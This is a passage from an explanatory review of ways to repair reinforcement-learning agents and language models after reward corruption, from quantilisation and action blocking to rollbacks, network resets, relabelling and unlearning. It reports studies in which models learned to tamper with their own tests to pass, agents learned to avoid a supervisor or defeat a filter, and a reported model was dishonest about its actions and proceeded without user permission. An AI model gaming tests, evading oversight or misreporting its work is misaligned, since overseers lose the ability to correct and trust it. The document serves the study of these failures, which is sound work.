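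On the 25-tile grid, only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile exceed the threshold. Picking among them at random should give an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. Across the three thresholds tested, the measured averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62 with two goal tiles and from 0.67 to 0.77 with four, close to the predictions. With one goal tile they ranged from 0.05 to 0.38, well below the predicted 0.45. The results varied widely between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

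Quantilisation leaves the wrong estimate uncorrected but makes the agent rely on it less. It also requires some idea of how many states are corrupt. The version for tasks where the agent cannot stay in one state must evaluate every fixed policy, and Everitt and colleagues present it as a theoretical device unsuitable for practical use.

### Averaging past rewards robustly

If a state-action pair returns the correct reward most of the time, the agent can learn the pair's value by limiting the influence of outliers. Maity and Mitra propose an algorithm that keeps every reward observed for each pair. Before each update, it splits that history in half and uses one half to set a lower and an upper cutoff. It moves any reward in the other half that lies outside the cutoffs to the nearest one and takes the average. A second limit caps the average while there are too few observations to trust it.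 The algorithm then uses this average instead of the latest reward in the Q-learning update.

In their example with false rewards of −299 and 299, 1% of observations are corrupt and the cutoffs exclude at least 8% at each end. Given enough data, the algorithm replaces the false rewards with ordinary ones, and the averages return to 1 and −1. In general, the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds, down to a floor proportional to the square root of the corrupted fraction. Maity and Mitra argue that such a floor is unavoidable.

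The guarantee requires the corrupted fraction to be known and to be less than one sixteenth. It doesn't help with a pair that always gives the wrong reward, such as the corrupt tile, because the correct rewards would be the outliers there. It also assumes fresh observations of every pair in every round, which an on-policy agent doesn't get.

Once the corruption has stopped, the long memory delays the repair, as it does for a plain average. An agent that has stored 1,000 corrupted rewards for one pair needs more than 15,000 clean ones before the corrupted share falls below one sixteenth. Deleting the older rewards avoids this delay, but it is safe only for someone who knows when the fix took effect.

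### Filtering each experience

Another approach lets the agent explore but controls what it learns from. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), describes a filter of this kind for off-policy agents, which can learn from a selection of stored experiences. It starts from a set of experiences known to be free of reward hacking. The agent uses these to train its value estimates and a reward model, which predicts the reward for each state-action pair. It then handles each new experience as follows:

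1. If the reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent stores the experience and learns from it as usual.
2. Otherwise, the agent makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It simulates both resulting policies and scores them with its current reward model and value estimates, which it keeps fixed during the comparison.
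4. It stores the experience if the copy trained with it scores at least as well. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

So the agent judges a surprising reward by how it would behave after learning from it. Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. In one gridworld, pressing a switch changed the observed reward for rocks from −1 to 10, although the true task was to collect diamonds. In a robot-arm task, holding the arm in a small region for 15 frames wrongly earned 50 points. Ordinary agents learned to exploit these faults. In all seven tasks, the filtered agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

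Looking ahead was necessary. A variant that compared the policy before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking, because by the time one step changed the policy, the agent's estimates already favoured the hack. Replacing suspicious rewards with large penalties worked less well than discarding the experiences. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the filter as without it.

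The main limitation for an already corrupted agent is that the filter depends on clean starting data. Without any training on such data, the filtered agent did no better than the ordinary one. Opryshko and colleagues also warn that the filter will admit a hack that the reward model has already learned to value, which might happen in the boat race.

If corruption has already occurred, the filter could even prevent recovery. Suppose the agent in the two-action example still values the faulty action at 1 when the reward is corrected. It takes the action, receives 0, and notices the disagreement. If learning from this experience switches one of the copies to the honest action, that copy scores 0.5 under the corrupted estimates and the other scores 1, so the agent discards a correct reward. Repairing an agent this way would require a reward model and value estimates from before the corruption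 began.

### Exploring from corrupted values

Sometimes no clean version exists, and the agent has to start from values learned on corrupted data. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn first from a fixed dataset and then from their own actions. They observe that corrupted data can give a policy heavy tails, meaning it assigns small probabilities to many bad actions. This resembles deliberate exploration, but no engineer chose the amount, and it wastes the agent's limited time.

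The RPEX method freezes the pretrained policy and adds a new, trainable one. In each state, both policies propose an action, and the agent usually picks the one with the higher value estimate. RPEX also applies a correction, which divides the action's advantage over the state's average value by the probability that its policy gave the action. A below-average action that its own policy rarely proposes therefore gets a heavy penalty. The new policy learns from both the old data and the new experience.

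He and colleagues corrupted 30% of the original dataset with random noise, then corrupted each later trajectory with 50% probability. The table gives the scores for corrupted rewards on three simulated robots, all pretrained with a method designed to withstand corruption.

| Robot | After pretraining | Ordinary further training | Added policy without the correction | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.6 | 49.7 | 67.1 | 73.6 |
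| Walker2d | 81.8 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 100.5 |
| Hopper | 72.9 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 100.6 |

Across twelve settings, which also included corrupted observations, actions and transitions, ordinary further training lowered the average score from 58.4 to 54.9, while RPEX raised it to 75.2. This is good evidence that how an agent explores affects how well it recovers while corruption continues. But the noise was random, and RPEX identifies bad actions using value estimates that the agent learned from corrupted data. If those estimates consistently overrated one action, RPEX would tend to choose it.

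### Blocking actions

The most direct way to control exploration is to have a supervisor or filter block the faulty action and make the agent do something else. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the effect on learning depends on which next action the agent uses in its update.

Q-learning always uses the best-rated next action, so it learns values as if there were no block. SARSA learns the value of behaving under the block if it uses the action that was carried out, but ignores the block, as Q-learning does, if it uses an action drawn from its own policy. Both versions of SARSA are on-policy, so Langlois and Everitt conclude that whether an agent learns on-policy or off-policy does not predict how it will respond.

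The earlier state has only one move, which leads to the choice between the two actions, and γ = 0.9. The agent rates the faulty action at 1 and the honest one at 0.5, and the supervisor now always replaces the faulty action with the honest one.

| Learner | Next action used in the update | Estimate for the earlier move |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best-rated action, although blocked | 0.90 |
| SARSA, own policy | Action the policy proposes | 0.88 |
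| SARSA, executed action | Honest action | 0.45 |

Only the last learner gets the earlier move right. All three still estimate the faulty action's value at 1, because the agent never takes it and so never updates the estimate. Blocking the action contains the error but doesn't repair it, so all three will immediately take the action again if the supervisor lifts the block.

SARSA with executed actions gets the earlier move right, but it can learn to avoid supervision. Suppose the agent can choose between a supervised room, where the block applies, and an unsupervised room with the same two actions and the same faulty grader. SARSA values the move to the supervised room at 0.45 and the move to the unsupervised room at about 0.88, whereas Q-learning values both at 0.9 and has no reason to prefer either. Langlois and Everitt also warn about filters, citing experiments by Saunders and colleagues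 in which the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter.

A corrective reward can remove the incentive to avoid the supervisor. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, designed it for agents whose reward or policy changes partway through a task. At the moment of the change, the agent receives

C = W(π, R, h) − W(π', R', h)

W is the agent's estimate of its future reward, h is the history so far, π and R are the old policy and reward, and π' and R' are the new ones. The payment offsets whatever the agent expects to gain or lose from the change, so the agent has no reason to prepare for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent that maximizes expected reward acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new one afterwards.

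Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Without correction, it gives everybody a wristband, which earns an expected reward of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. The corrective reward cancels the gain from the extra drinks, so the robot goes back to judging by age.

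In the supervised room, the expected return under the agent's policy was 0.975 and the honest action gives 0.5, so the corrective reward is 0.475. The two rooms then look equally good to the agent, and it stops avoiding the supervisor. But the corrective reward is based on the corrupted estimate, so it also keeps the earlier move overrated. An engineer has to choose between an agent that has correct values but avoids the supervisor and one that accepts the supervisor but keeps some of the wrong values.

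### Avoided states keep their errors

The main objection to controlling exploration first is that an agent that avoids a state can't learn that the state's reward has been corrected, so controlling exploration prevents the repair when the corruption has already ended. While the corruption persists, the agent loses nothing by avoiding a state-action pair that always gives the wrong reward. An engineer who has just applied a patch may not know which case applies.

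For an overrated action, blocking too much usually does less harm than blocking too little. If the reward was already correct, blocking leaves the estimate at 1, and the agent will need about seven visits to change its preference once the block ends. If the reward was still wrong, lifting the block too early brings the faulty behaviour back for as long as the fault lasts. This comparison changes if a single visit can do serious harm, because then even seven visits are too many. The comparison reverses for an underrated action, because the agent already avoids it and restricting exploration further can make the error permanent.

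The agent can escape the dilemma if it can learn about a reward without collecting it. Everitt and colleagues point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state, so it has nothing to check a corrupt state's false reward against. They propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really worth anything. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe, or by taking a majority vote over observations from more than 2q states, which means five states are enough when two are corrupt.

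An off-policy agent can use such answers directly. If a trusted person labels stored examples of the faulty action with its true reward, training on them lowers the action's estimated value without the agent having to take it again. This works only if the corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information. If the people who supply the labels share the grader's mistake, asking more of these people will not reveal the mistake.

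## The case for discarding what was learned

Continued training and controlled exploration both leave the corrupted values in the agent and rely on later experience to correct them. It is hard to check that the correction reaches everything the fault affected in a network whose shared parameters affect many states at once. On a more drastic view, the only certain repair is to remove everything the agent learned after the corruption began. A copy of the agent saved on Monday cannot contain the effects of a fault that began on Tuesday, so engineers can restore it without having to find or measure those effects.

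### Returning to a saved copy

Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a rollback may involve little more than loading a file. The agent loses what it learned after that copy was saved. Suppose a fault begins at step 400,000, the engineer notices it at step 1,000,000, and copies are saved every 50,000 steps. Returning to a copy from before the fault discards between 600,000 and 650,000 steps of learning, both good and bad. Nearly all of that loss comes from the delay in noticing the fault, so saving more often would barely help.

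The engineer also has to know when the fault began, and testing the saved copies for bad behaviour can give too late a date. In the two-action example, the faulty action's estimate is 0.47 after six corrupted visits, just below the honest action's 0.5. A copy saved then prefers the honest action and would pass a behaviour test, but one more corrupted visit would reverse its preference. If the corruption has ended, this hardly matters, because the next visit lowers the estimate. If the corruption persists, rolling back to that copy delays the reversal by only about 20 episodes. Rolling back further than the tests suggest is safer but loses more good learning.

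### Retraining from scratch

If no copy is known to be clean, the remaining option is to retrain from scratch with new parameters. Researchers measure unlearning methods against this kind of retraining, which is extremely expensive for a large language model.

Developers sometimes abandon a finished or nearly finished model. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that OpenAI dropped a release it had planned for October. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission. OpenAI judged that these regressions, whatever their cause, made the model not worth releasing despite some real improvements.

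Retraining doesn't help if the agent encounters the same faulty reward again, because that reward will corrupt the new value estimates just as it would corrupt reset ones. But discarding the old parameters sometimes loses less than it seems to, because a network that has trained for a long time can be worse at learning than a new one.

### Resetting part of a network

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known demonstration. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with a replay buffer, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. One agent collected 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone, and then resumed normal training. It still had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

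A second experiment showed that an agent can collect adequate data and still fail to learn from it. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly, so Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a new network. The new network improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance.

Their remedy is to periodically reinitialize the last few layers of the network while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, whose networks are small, they reset every layer. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results.

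| Algorithm and tasks | Reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All layers, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The gain for SAC is the least certain of the three because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Where the ordinary agent was already doing well, a reset agent regained its earlier performance within a few thousand steps because it kept its replay buffer. Emptying the buffer as well seriously harmed performance.

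This complicates repair because the rewards in these experiments were correct, whereas after corruption an engineer can't trust the rewards in the buffer. But the buffer's records of which state followed which action are still sound. If the engineer can recompute the rewards for those records with the corrected reward program, the agent can keep them and recover quickly. If the rewards came from a person or from a sensor that no longer exists, the engineer may have to choose between keeping a buffer that would train the fault back into the agent and using a much smaller one.

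### Networks that stop learning

Researchers now usually call this problem loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn something new after earlier training. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) looked for it in agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The agents collected jewels in 100 small mazes. Between rounds of training, Juliani and Ash either shuffled the pixels the agent saw, replaced the mazes, or added new mazes to the old ones.

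After shuffling or replacement, agents that kept their parameters did worse than agents that began each round with new parameters. The replacement mazes came from the same distribution as the originals, so even a mild change was enough to cause this. When the mazes accumulated, keeping the parameters helped somewhat in training, but agents that did so performed worse on unseen mazes than agents that started afresh.

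Resetting only the last layer failed under all three kinds of change, so the remedy that worked for off-policy agents does not necessarily work in other settings. Two gentler methods did help. One shrinks all the parameters and adds a little noise, and the other continually pulls them back towards their starting values. The second has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know when the change happened.

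*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) connects the problem to exploration. It studies PPO agents that choose continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, by drawing from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Training tends to narrow the curve. Under fairly mild conditions, the size of the gradient, which drives each update, then grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the curvature of the objective in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the curvature rises about a hundredfold, and the largest stable learning rate falls by the same factor.

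The experiments suggest that several known remedies work because they indirectly affect σ. If so, an agent that has settled on a faulty action might need wider exploration and smaller updates, and could keep most of what it has learned. The mathematics covers only Gaussian policies, so it may not apply to language models, which choose from a discrete set of tokens.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that GPT-style language models trained on ordinary text also lose plasticity, including some trained on the same kind of text throughout. The loss appeared later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of parameters, and the paper tentatively predicts that standard language models will eventually have the problem too.

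Although none of these experiments corrupted a reward, they weaken the case for simply continuing to train, because a network may fail to learn a corrected reward even when every reward it receives is right. It is an open question how often a corrupted agent already has this difficulty learning by the time someone fixes the reward.

### Restarting when the reward changes

A learner can also discard its estimates automatically when it detects a change. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, designed the most general algorithm of this kind, MASTER. It runs one long instance of an ordinary learning algorithm that produces optimistic estimates of the best achievable reward. At random times, it pauses that instance and runs a short one that has no memory of earlier rewards.

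MASTER restarts from scratch if either of two tests fails. The first fails when an instance has earned clearly more than the optimistic estimates allow, which means that something has improved. The second fails when rewards have fallen clearly short of the estimates, which means that something has got worse. Together, the tests cover both underestimates and overestimates. When the faulty action's reward drops from 1 to 0, the agent's earnings collapse. When an underrated action's reward rises, the old instance would seldom detect the change, but a new one has not learned to avoid that action.

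The guarantee concerns dynamic regret, the total shortfall against the best policy for each moment. Leaving out factors other than the number and size of the changes, it is

Dynamic regret = Õ(min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T})

T is the number of rounds, L is the number of stretches during which the environment stays the same, and Δ is the total change. The algorithm needs neither L nor Δ as an input. A fault that starts and later ends creates three stretches, however long it lasts.

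Later work has undone most of this. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that neither test can fail and trigger a restart in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps, so in practice MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. With the constants included, their formula gives MASTER a regret bound of about 1.4 billion over a million rounds, although regret cannot exceed a million when rewards are between 0 and 1. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, found an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. One step conditions on an event that changes certain probabilities but keeps using the old ones. They know of no way to fix it, and without that step the bound is invalid.

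Their replacement, DARLING, keeps detection separate from learning. At regular intervals it runs an episode of random actions and passes the results only to a detector, which tracks the rewards and next states for every state-action pair at every step of the episode. If the average of any of these records shifts, DARLING restarts the learner. For N changes in T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, its regret grows as √(SAH³NT), apart from logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows no algorithm can do better in general. For the two-action example with one correction in a million episodes, the formula gives about 1,400.

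The bound requires the changes to be far enough apart and the random episodes to reach every place where a change might occur. The agent therefore does not detect a corrected reward in a state it never reaches.

A more basic problem with using detectors for repair is that they respond to any change. An agent with a good detector restarts when a fault begins as well as when it ends, and after the first restart it learns the faulty reward more quickly. This scores well on dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for the rewards it was receiving at the time. When corruption persists, there is no change to detect. An engineer who has just corrected the reward knows when it changed and can restart the learner by hand. Detection is most useful when someone else maintains the reward and changes it without notice.

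Full restarts also discard a lot of sound learning. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) starts from an algorithm that periodically resets every value estimate to the highest possible value, so that the agent tries everything again. The paper's partial restart raises each estimate only by the largest amount by which the correct value could have changed. If a patch could have changed a one-step reward by at most 0.2, an estimate of 0.3 rises to 0.5 instead of the maximum of 1. The agent still tests anything that may have become the best option, but spends less time on the rest.

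Nonaka and colleagues also tried restarting only when recent rewards suggested it would help, and adjusting only part of the table. At best, they cut dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated tasks and 91% in a task designed to be hard to explore. Adjusting part of the table requires an upper limit on the size of the change, which someone who has both the old and new reward programs can often supply. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (2023) suggests a similar compromise on theoretical grounds, with extra exploration after each change and a restart from scratch once the exploration stops helping.

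### What a rollback would have missed at OpenAI

All these methods treat the fault as something inside one learner, but the goblin habit in OpenAI's language models had spread well beyond one model. OpenAI first saw it clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked that a check of verbal habits include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

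The decisive clue was that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 66.7% of ChatGPT's goblin mentions but only 2.5% of its answers, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as elsewhere. The personality's prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. OpenAI then found the faulty reward by using Codex to compare training answers with and without creature words.

OpenAI describes a loop that could have strengthened the habit and helped carry it beyond the Nerdy prompt. Playful answers earn more reward, and some of them mention goblins. The model then produces more such answers, and developers use some of its answers as fine-tuning data, which strengthens the habit further. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well as goblins. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of these were legitimate.

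In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. This removed a prompt that triggered the habit but did not retrain the model. The corrected reward and the filtered data came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back, so it evidently believes the model still has the habit.

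Rolling GPT-5.4 back to an earlier copy would not have changed the reward program or the stored answers. It is also unclear how far back to go, since OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. A clean copy of one model would have protected its successor only if OpenAI had also cleaned up everything else used to train the successor.

Earlier training can also change the effect of later training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models to mention goblins under one system prompt and tested them under others. They measured how narrow the habit was by subtracting its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. The difference averaged 63.5 percentage points for ordinary models but only 4.8 for models that had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt. Much of that drop is expected,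 because the earlier training had already taught the habit in the default setting. But in every combination they tried, earlier training also made later training spread more widely when the two taught different behaviours. This is a reason to discard more of the earlier training than the visible habit.

### Contaminated data in the next model

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how little contaminated data it takes to corrupt a later model. The task is to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file tests that answer. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem or by tampering with the test.

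OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 example solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of those were cheats, which the filter could not catch because a successful cheat passes the test. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on these examples and trained them further with GRPO, using the same faulty test as the reward. The models therefore learned first from contaminated data and then from a reward that was still corrupted.

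One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, did not learn to cheat when trained by reinforcement learning without the examples. After fine-tuning on them it still almost never cheated, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning it began to exploit the test, and it ended up cheating on 96% of problems. A check between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would have passed it, just as a check would pass the copy of the two-action agent with an estimate of 0.47. Llama3.1-8B, trained the same way, hardly cheated, so susceptibility varies a good deal between models.

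When Khalifa and colleagues deleted the cheats, fewer than 200 examples, and repeated the whole procedure with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems. This is the best evidence for discarding, since removing so little data prevented the cheating even though the reward was still wrong. An incomplete deletion may achieve much less. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, Llama3.2-3B eventually cheated on about 80% of problems whether cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data, though it took longer to do so when the share was smaller.

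Two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning without the examples still learned to cheat. Restarting those two from the original model and repeating the same training would probably produce the same fault.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried keeping the contaminated Qwen2.5-7B and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model passed by cheating. Cheating fell below 20%, and the model kept getting better at the real task. That is a good result for a method that discards nothing, although the team applied the penalties during reinforcement learning, before the habit had fully developed. Some cheating also remained on a different set of programming problems, where the penalties reduced it from 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests to 15%, compared with 3% for the original model.

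Deleting the cheats requires an exact check of every stored answer, but only once, before training. The penalty requires detecting tampering throughout training, which in this task means comparing the files before and after. Khalifa and colleagues recommend deletion wherever the one-time check is feasible and the penalty otherwise.

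## The case for editing the learned behaviour directly

The remaining view is that engineers should change only the faulty part of what the agent learned, without sending the agent back into the bad states.

The simplest edit is to overwrite the wrong entry in the agent's table. In the two-action example, an engineer can lower the faulty action's estimate from 1 to 0, and the agent immediately prefers the honest action. But the earlier move that leads to the choice keeps its estimate of 0.9, twice the correct value. On a longer route, an entry ten moves before the choice would still be 0.17 too high. A neural network has no single entry to overwrite. The methods below try to change everything the fault affected, and they differ mainly in what the engineer has to know beforehand.

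### Relabelling stored experience

If the corrected reward program can score the records in an off-policy agent's replay buffer, the engineer can repair the values offline:

1. Replace the reward in every record with the corrected one.
2. Draw records at random and apply the Q-learning update to each, without letting the agent act.
3. Resume normal operation when the estimates stop changing.

The agent's habit of choosing the faulty action helps here, because it has filled the buffer with records of that action. If they make up 95% of the buffer and α is 0.1, about 23 draws bring the action's estimate below 0.1, whereas continued live training took around 300 episodes. Deleting the bad records would leave the estimate at 1, because no update would then involve the faulty action.

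Relabelling requires a correct reward for every record, but nobody has to know which records were wrong or when the fault began. The records must also contain whatever the reward program reads, so a buffer that kept only the scores of a model's answers cannot be relabelled.

The buffer also has no record to relabel if the agent underrated an action so badly that it never tried it. With a neural network, the maximum in the Q-learning target may fall on an action with no records. The network's estimate for that action is little more than a guess, and no new experience will correct it. Algorithms for learning from fixed datasets therefore usually keep the agent close to the actions in the data.

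SARSA needs more care than Q-learning because its target uses the next action, and the stored next actions came from the corrupted policy. Relabelling the rewards but keeping those actions gives the earlier move a value of 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0) = 0.0225. That value is right for an agent that still chooses the faulty action 95% of the time, but far too low for one that has stopped choosing it. The engineer has to draw the next action from the current policy instead.

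### Replanning and successor features

An agent that keeps a model of its environment can recompute its values by planning. It takes the transition probabilities from the model and the corrected reward from the engineer, then repeatedly applies the Bellman operator to the whole value table. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to remove 99% of the largest error. This also removes the errors that bootstrapping had spread to earlier states.

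Successor features are a compromise between planning and ordinary value estimates. The designer describes each step by a list of features φ and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = w·φ. Instead of learning future reward directly, the agent learns the discounted total of each feature that it expects to encounter under its policy:

ψ(s,a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The value estimate is then Q(s,a) = w·ψ(s,a). After a reward correction, the engineer changes only the weights w, which updates every value estimate at once.

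In the two-action example, one feature can count honest actions and the other faulty ones. For the earlier move, ψ is 0.9 × (0.05, 0.95) = (0.045, 0.855). The corrupted weights (0.5, 1) give a value of 0.88. The corrected weights (0.5, 0) give 0.0225 because ψ still describes the old policy. Relabelled SARSA gives the same value for the same reason. The values at the choice itself are now right, so the agent picks the honest action there. But if the earlier state also had a second move worth 0.2, the agent would take that move and never reach the choice. Recomputing ψ for the new policy fixes this by raising the first move's value to about 0.43, or 0.45 without exploration. So if the fault also changed where the agent goes, a repair needs to recompute ψ as well as change the weights.

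Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, used replanning to restore agents that an attacker had misled. Their method links many separate agents, such as a fleet of vehicles, through a trusted server, and has three stages:

1. Preparation. While the agents train, each fits a local model of how its environment responds to actions and reports the model's error to the server. The server uses these errors to find starting parameters from which any agent can adapt quickly.
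2. Diagnosis. Before deployment, a poisoned agent downloads those parameters and adjusts them with a few steps of experience in its real environment.
3. Recovery. The agent generates imagined experience from the adjusted model and uses it to correct its policy.

In a 3D grid world, poisoned policies performed well again after two episodes of interaction, and the method also worked on a pole-balancing task. The attack in these experiments altered the physics of the training environment, such as surface friction, but did not change the reward. Replanning should work at least as well against a corrupted reward, because the shared model records only states and actions, and a false reward doesn't make those records wrong. A false reward can still affect which states the agent visited, and therefore how accurate the model is in the states it didn't visit. The two episodes also don't include preparation,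 which requires a set of agents in similar environments.

All these recomputations repair only past corruption. If the live environment still gives the wrong reward somewhere, on-policy training will bring the fault back, as it did after a reset. Relabelling with an incomplete correction is worse still, because the agent will then settle on the remaining false reward without having to explore.

### Forgetting an environment

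Sometimes nobody knows what the correct reward was, only that the agent should not have learned from a particular environment. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent trained in several environments, where the owner of one later withdraws permission to use it. The paper defines forgetting an environment as performing badly in it, whereas the usual standard is to match an agent retrained without it.

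One of their two methods lets the agent wander through the unwanted environment at random, to collect experience without using what it has learned there. It then trains the agent on that experience to minimise

L = E[‖Q_new(s)‖] over states in the unwanted environment + E[‖Q_new(s) − Q_old(s)‖] over states elsewhere

where ‖ ‖ is the largest absolute value across the actions. One part of the loss drives the values in the unwanted environment towards zero, and the other holds the remaining values where they were. In practice the method can check only a sample of the other states. It can also forget too much, since the environments share parameters and the protective part of the loss may take effect late. Ye and colleagues warn against the apparently simpler course of reversing the sign of the reward, which could disrupt the agent's behaviour everywhere.

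Their other method changes the environment instead. In each round:

1. A poisoning program alters what happens after some actions, for instance by adding a false obstacle.
2. The agent trains in the altered environment.
3. The program earns a reward for how far the agent's policy has moved in the unwanted environment and how well it still does elsewhere, and adjusts its next alteration accordingly.

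The agent ends up with new, false knowledge in place of the old. Ye and colleagues expect this to harm its performance in other environments less than lowering the values would.

Neither method corrects a value. Applied to the state with two actions, the loss would push both estimates to zero, so the agent would also lose its correct estimate of the honest action. The protective part would keep the estimate for the earlier move at 0.9, because that state lies outside the region to be forgotten. The agent would still move to the state with two actions, but would then have no reason to prefer either one. This kind of unlearning therefore suits a region where the agent should have no skill, and it requires someone to define that region and to have labelled experience from it. Ye and colleagues note that the agent can regain the lost knowledge by training there again. This helps once the reward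 is correct, but if the corruption persists, the agent will relearn the fault.

### Removing chosen trajectories

A trajectory is the record of one run through a task. Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TRAJDELETER*, remove the influence of selected trajectories from an agent that learned from a fixed dataset. Their method continues training from the existing agent in two phases:

1. Forgetting, for 8,000 steps. The policy changes so as to maximise E[Q] over states in the trajectories to keep, minus λ times E[Q] over states in the trajectories to remove. The constant λ, set to 1, balances the two aims.
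2. Convergence training, for 2,000 steps. Using only the trajectories to keep, the method pulls the agent's value estimates back towards those of the original agent and updates the policy to match.

Skipping the second phase lowered the simulated Hopper robot's return by about 1,300 points, from roughly 3,400. The whole procedure took a little over three minutes, about 1.5% of the time needed to retrain from scratch.

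To test it as a repair, Gong and colleagues poisoned part of the data by setting the actions in some trajectories to 1.5 times their mean value. The table shows the changes in return, relative to agents retrained on clean data, when they poisoned 5% of the data.

| Robot | Poisoned agent | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −38.6% | +1.9% |
| HalfCheetah | −5.3% | −1.4% |
| Walker2D | −18.4% | −0.3% |

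Poisoning 1% did about as much harm. Averaged over the two poisoning rates, the three robots' losses were 37.0%, 7.0% and 18.8%, and unlearning brought all three back to within 2% of clean retraining.

Gong and colleagues also compared TrajDeleter with simpler methods, using an auditing program that detects from an agent's value estimates whether a trajectory still influences the agent. After an equally short period of further training on only the remaining data, the auditor still detected 74%, 44% and 60% of the removed trajectories on the three robots. Assigning random rewards to the unwanted trajectories reduced this to 52%, 28% and 33%, and TrajDeleter reduced it to 7%, 0.5% and 9%. This comparison somewhat overstates TrajDeleter's advantage because its forgetting phase directly lowers value estimates, so the recovered returns are better evidence.

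The poison and the robots both make this case easier than one with a corrupted reward. In the two-action example, every trajectory passes through the same state, so with λ = 1 the two parts of the forgetting objective cancel and the policy doesn't change. The value estimates would not improve either. During forgetting they still train on all the data, including the false rewards, and during convergence training they move back towards the original, corrupted estimates. The method should work better when the bad trajectories pass through states that other trajectories don't visit.

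The engineer must know which trajectories are bad. When Gong and colleagues repeatedly taught an agent the same trajectories and removed them again, up to ten times, its returns stayed within 4% of the original. Repeated removal appears harmless, but the agent can relearn the trajectories so easily that the engineer must also delete the bad data from the buffer.

### Agents that keep learning

An online agent's faulty estimates affect what it does next and therefore what data it collects, which doesn't happen with a fixed dataset. Deleting the faulty records still leaves later records that the fault helped to produce. Two papers from 2026 address this problem directly.

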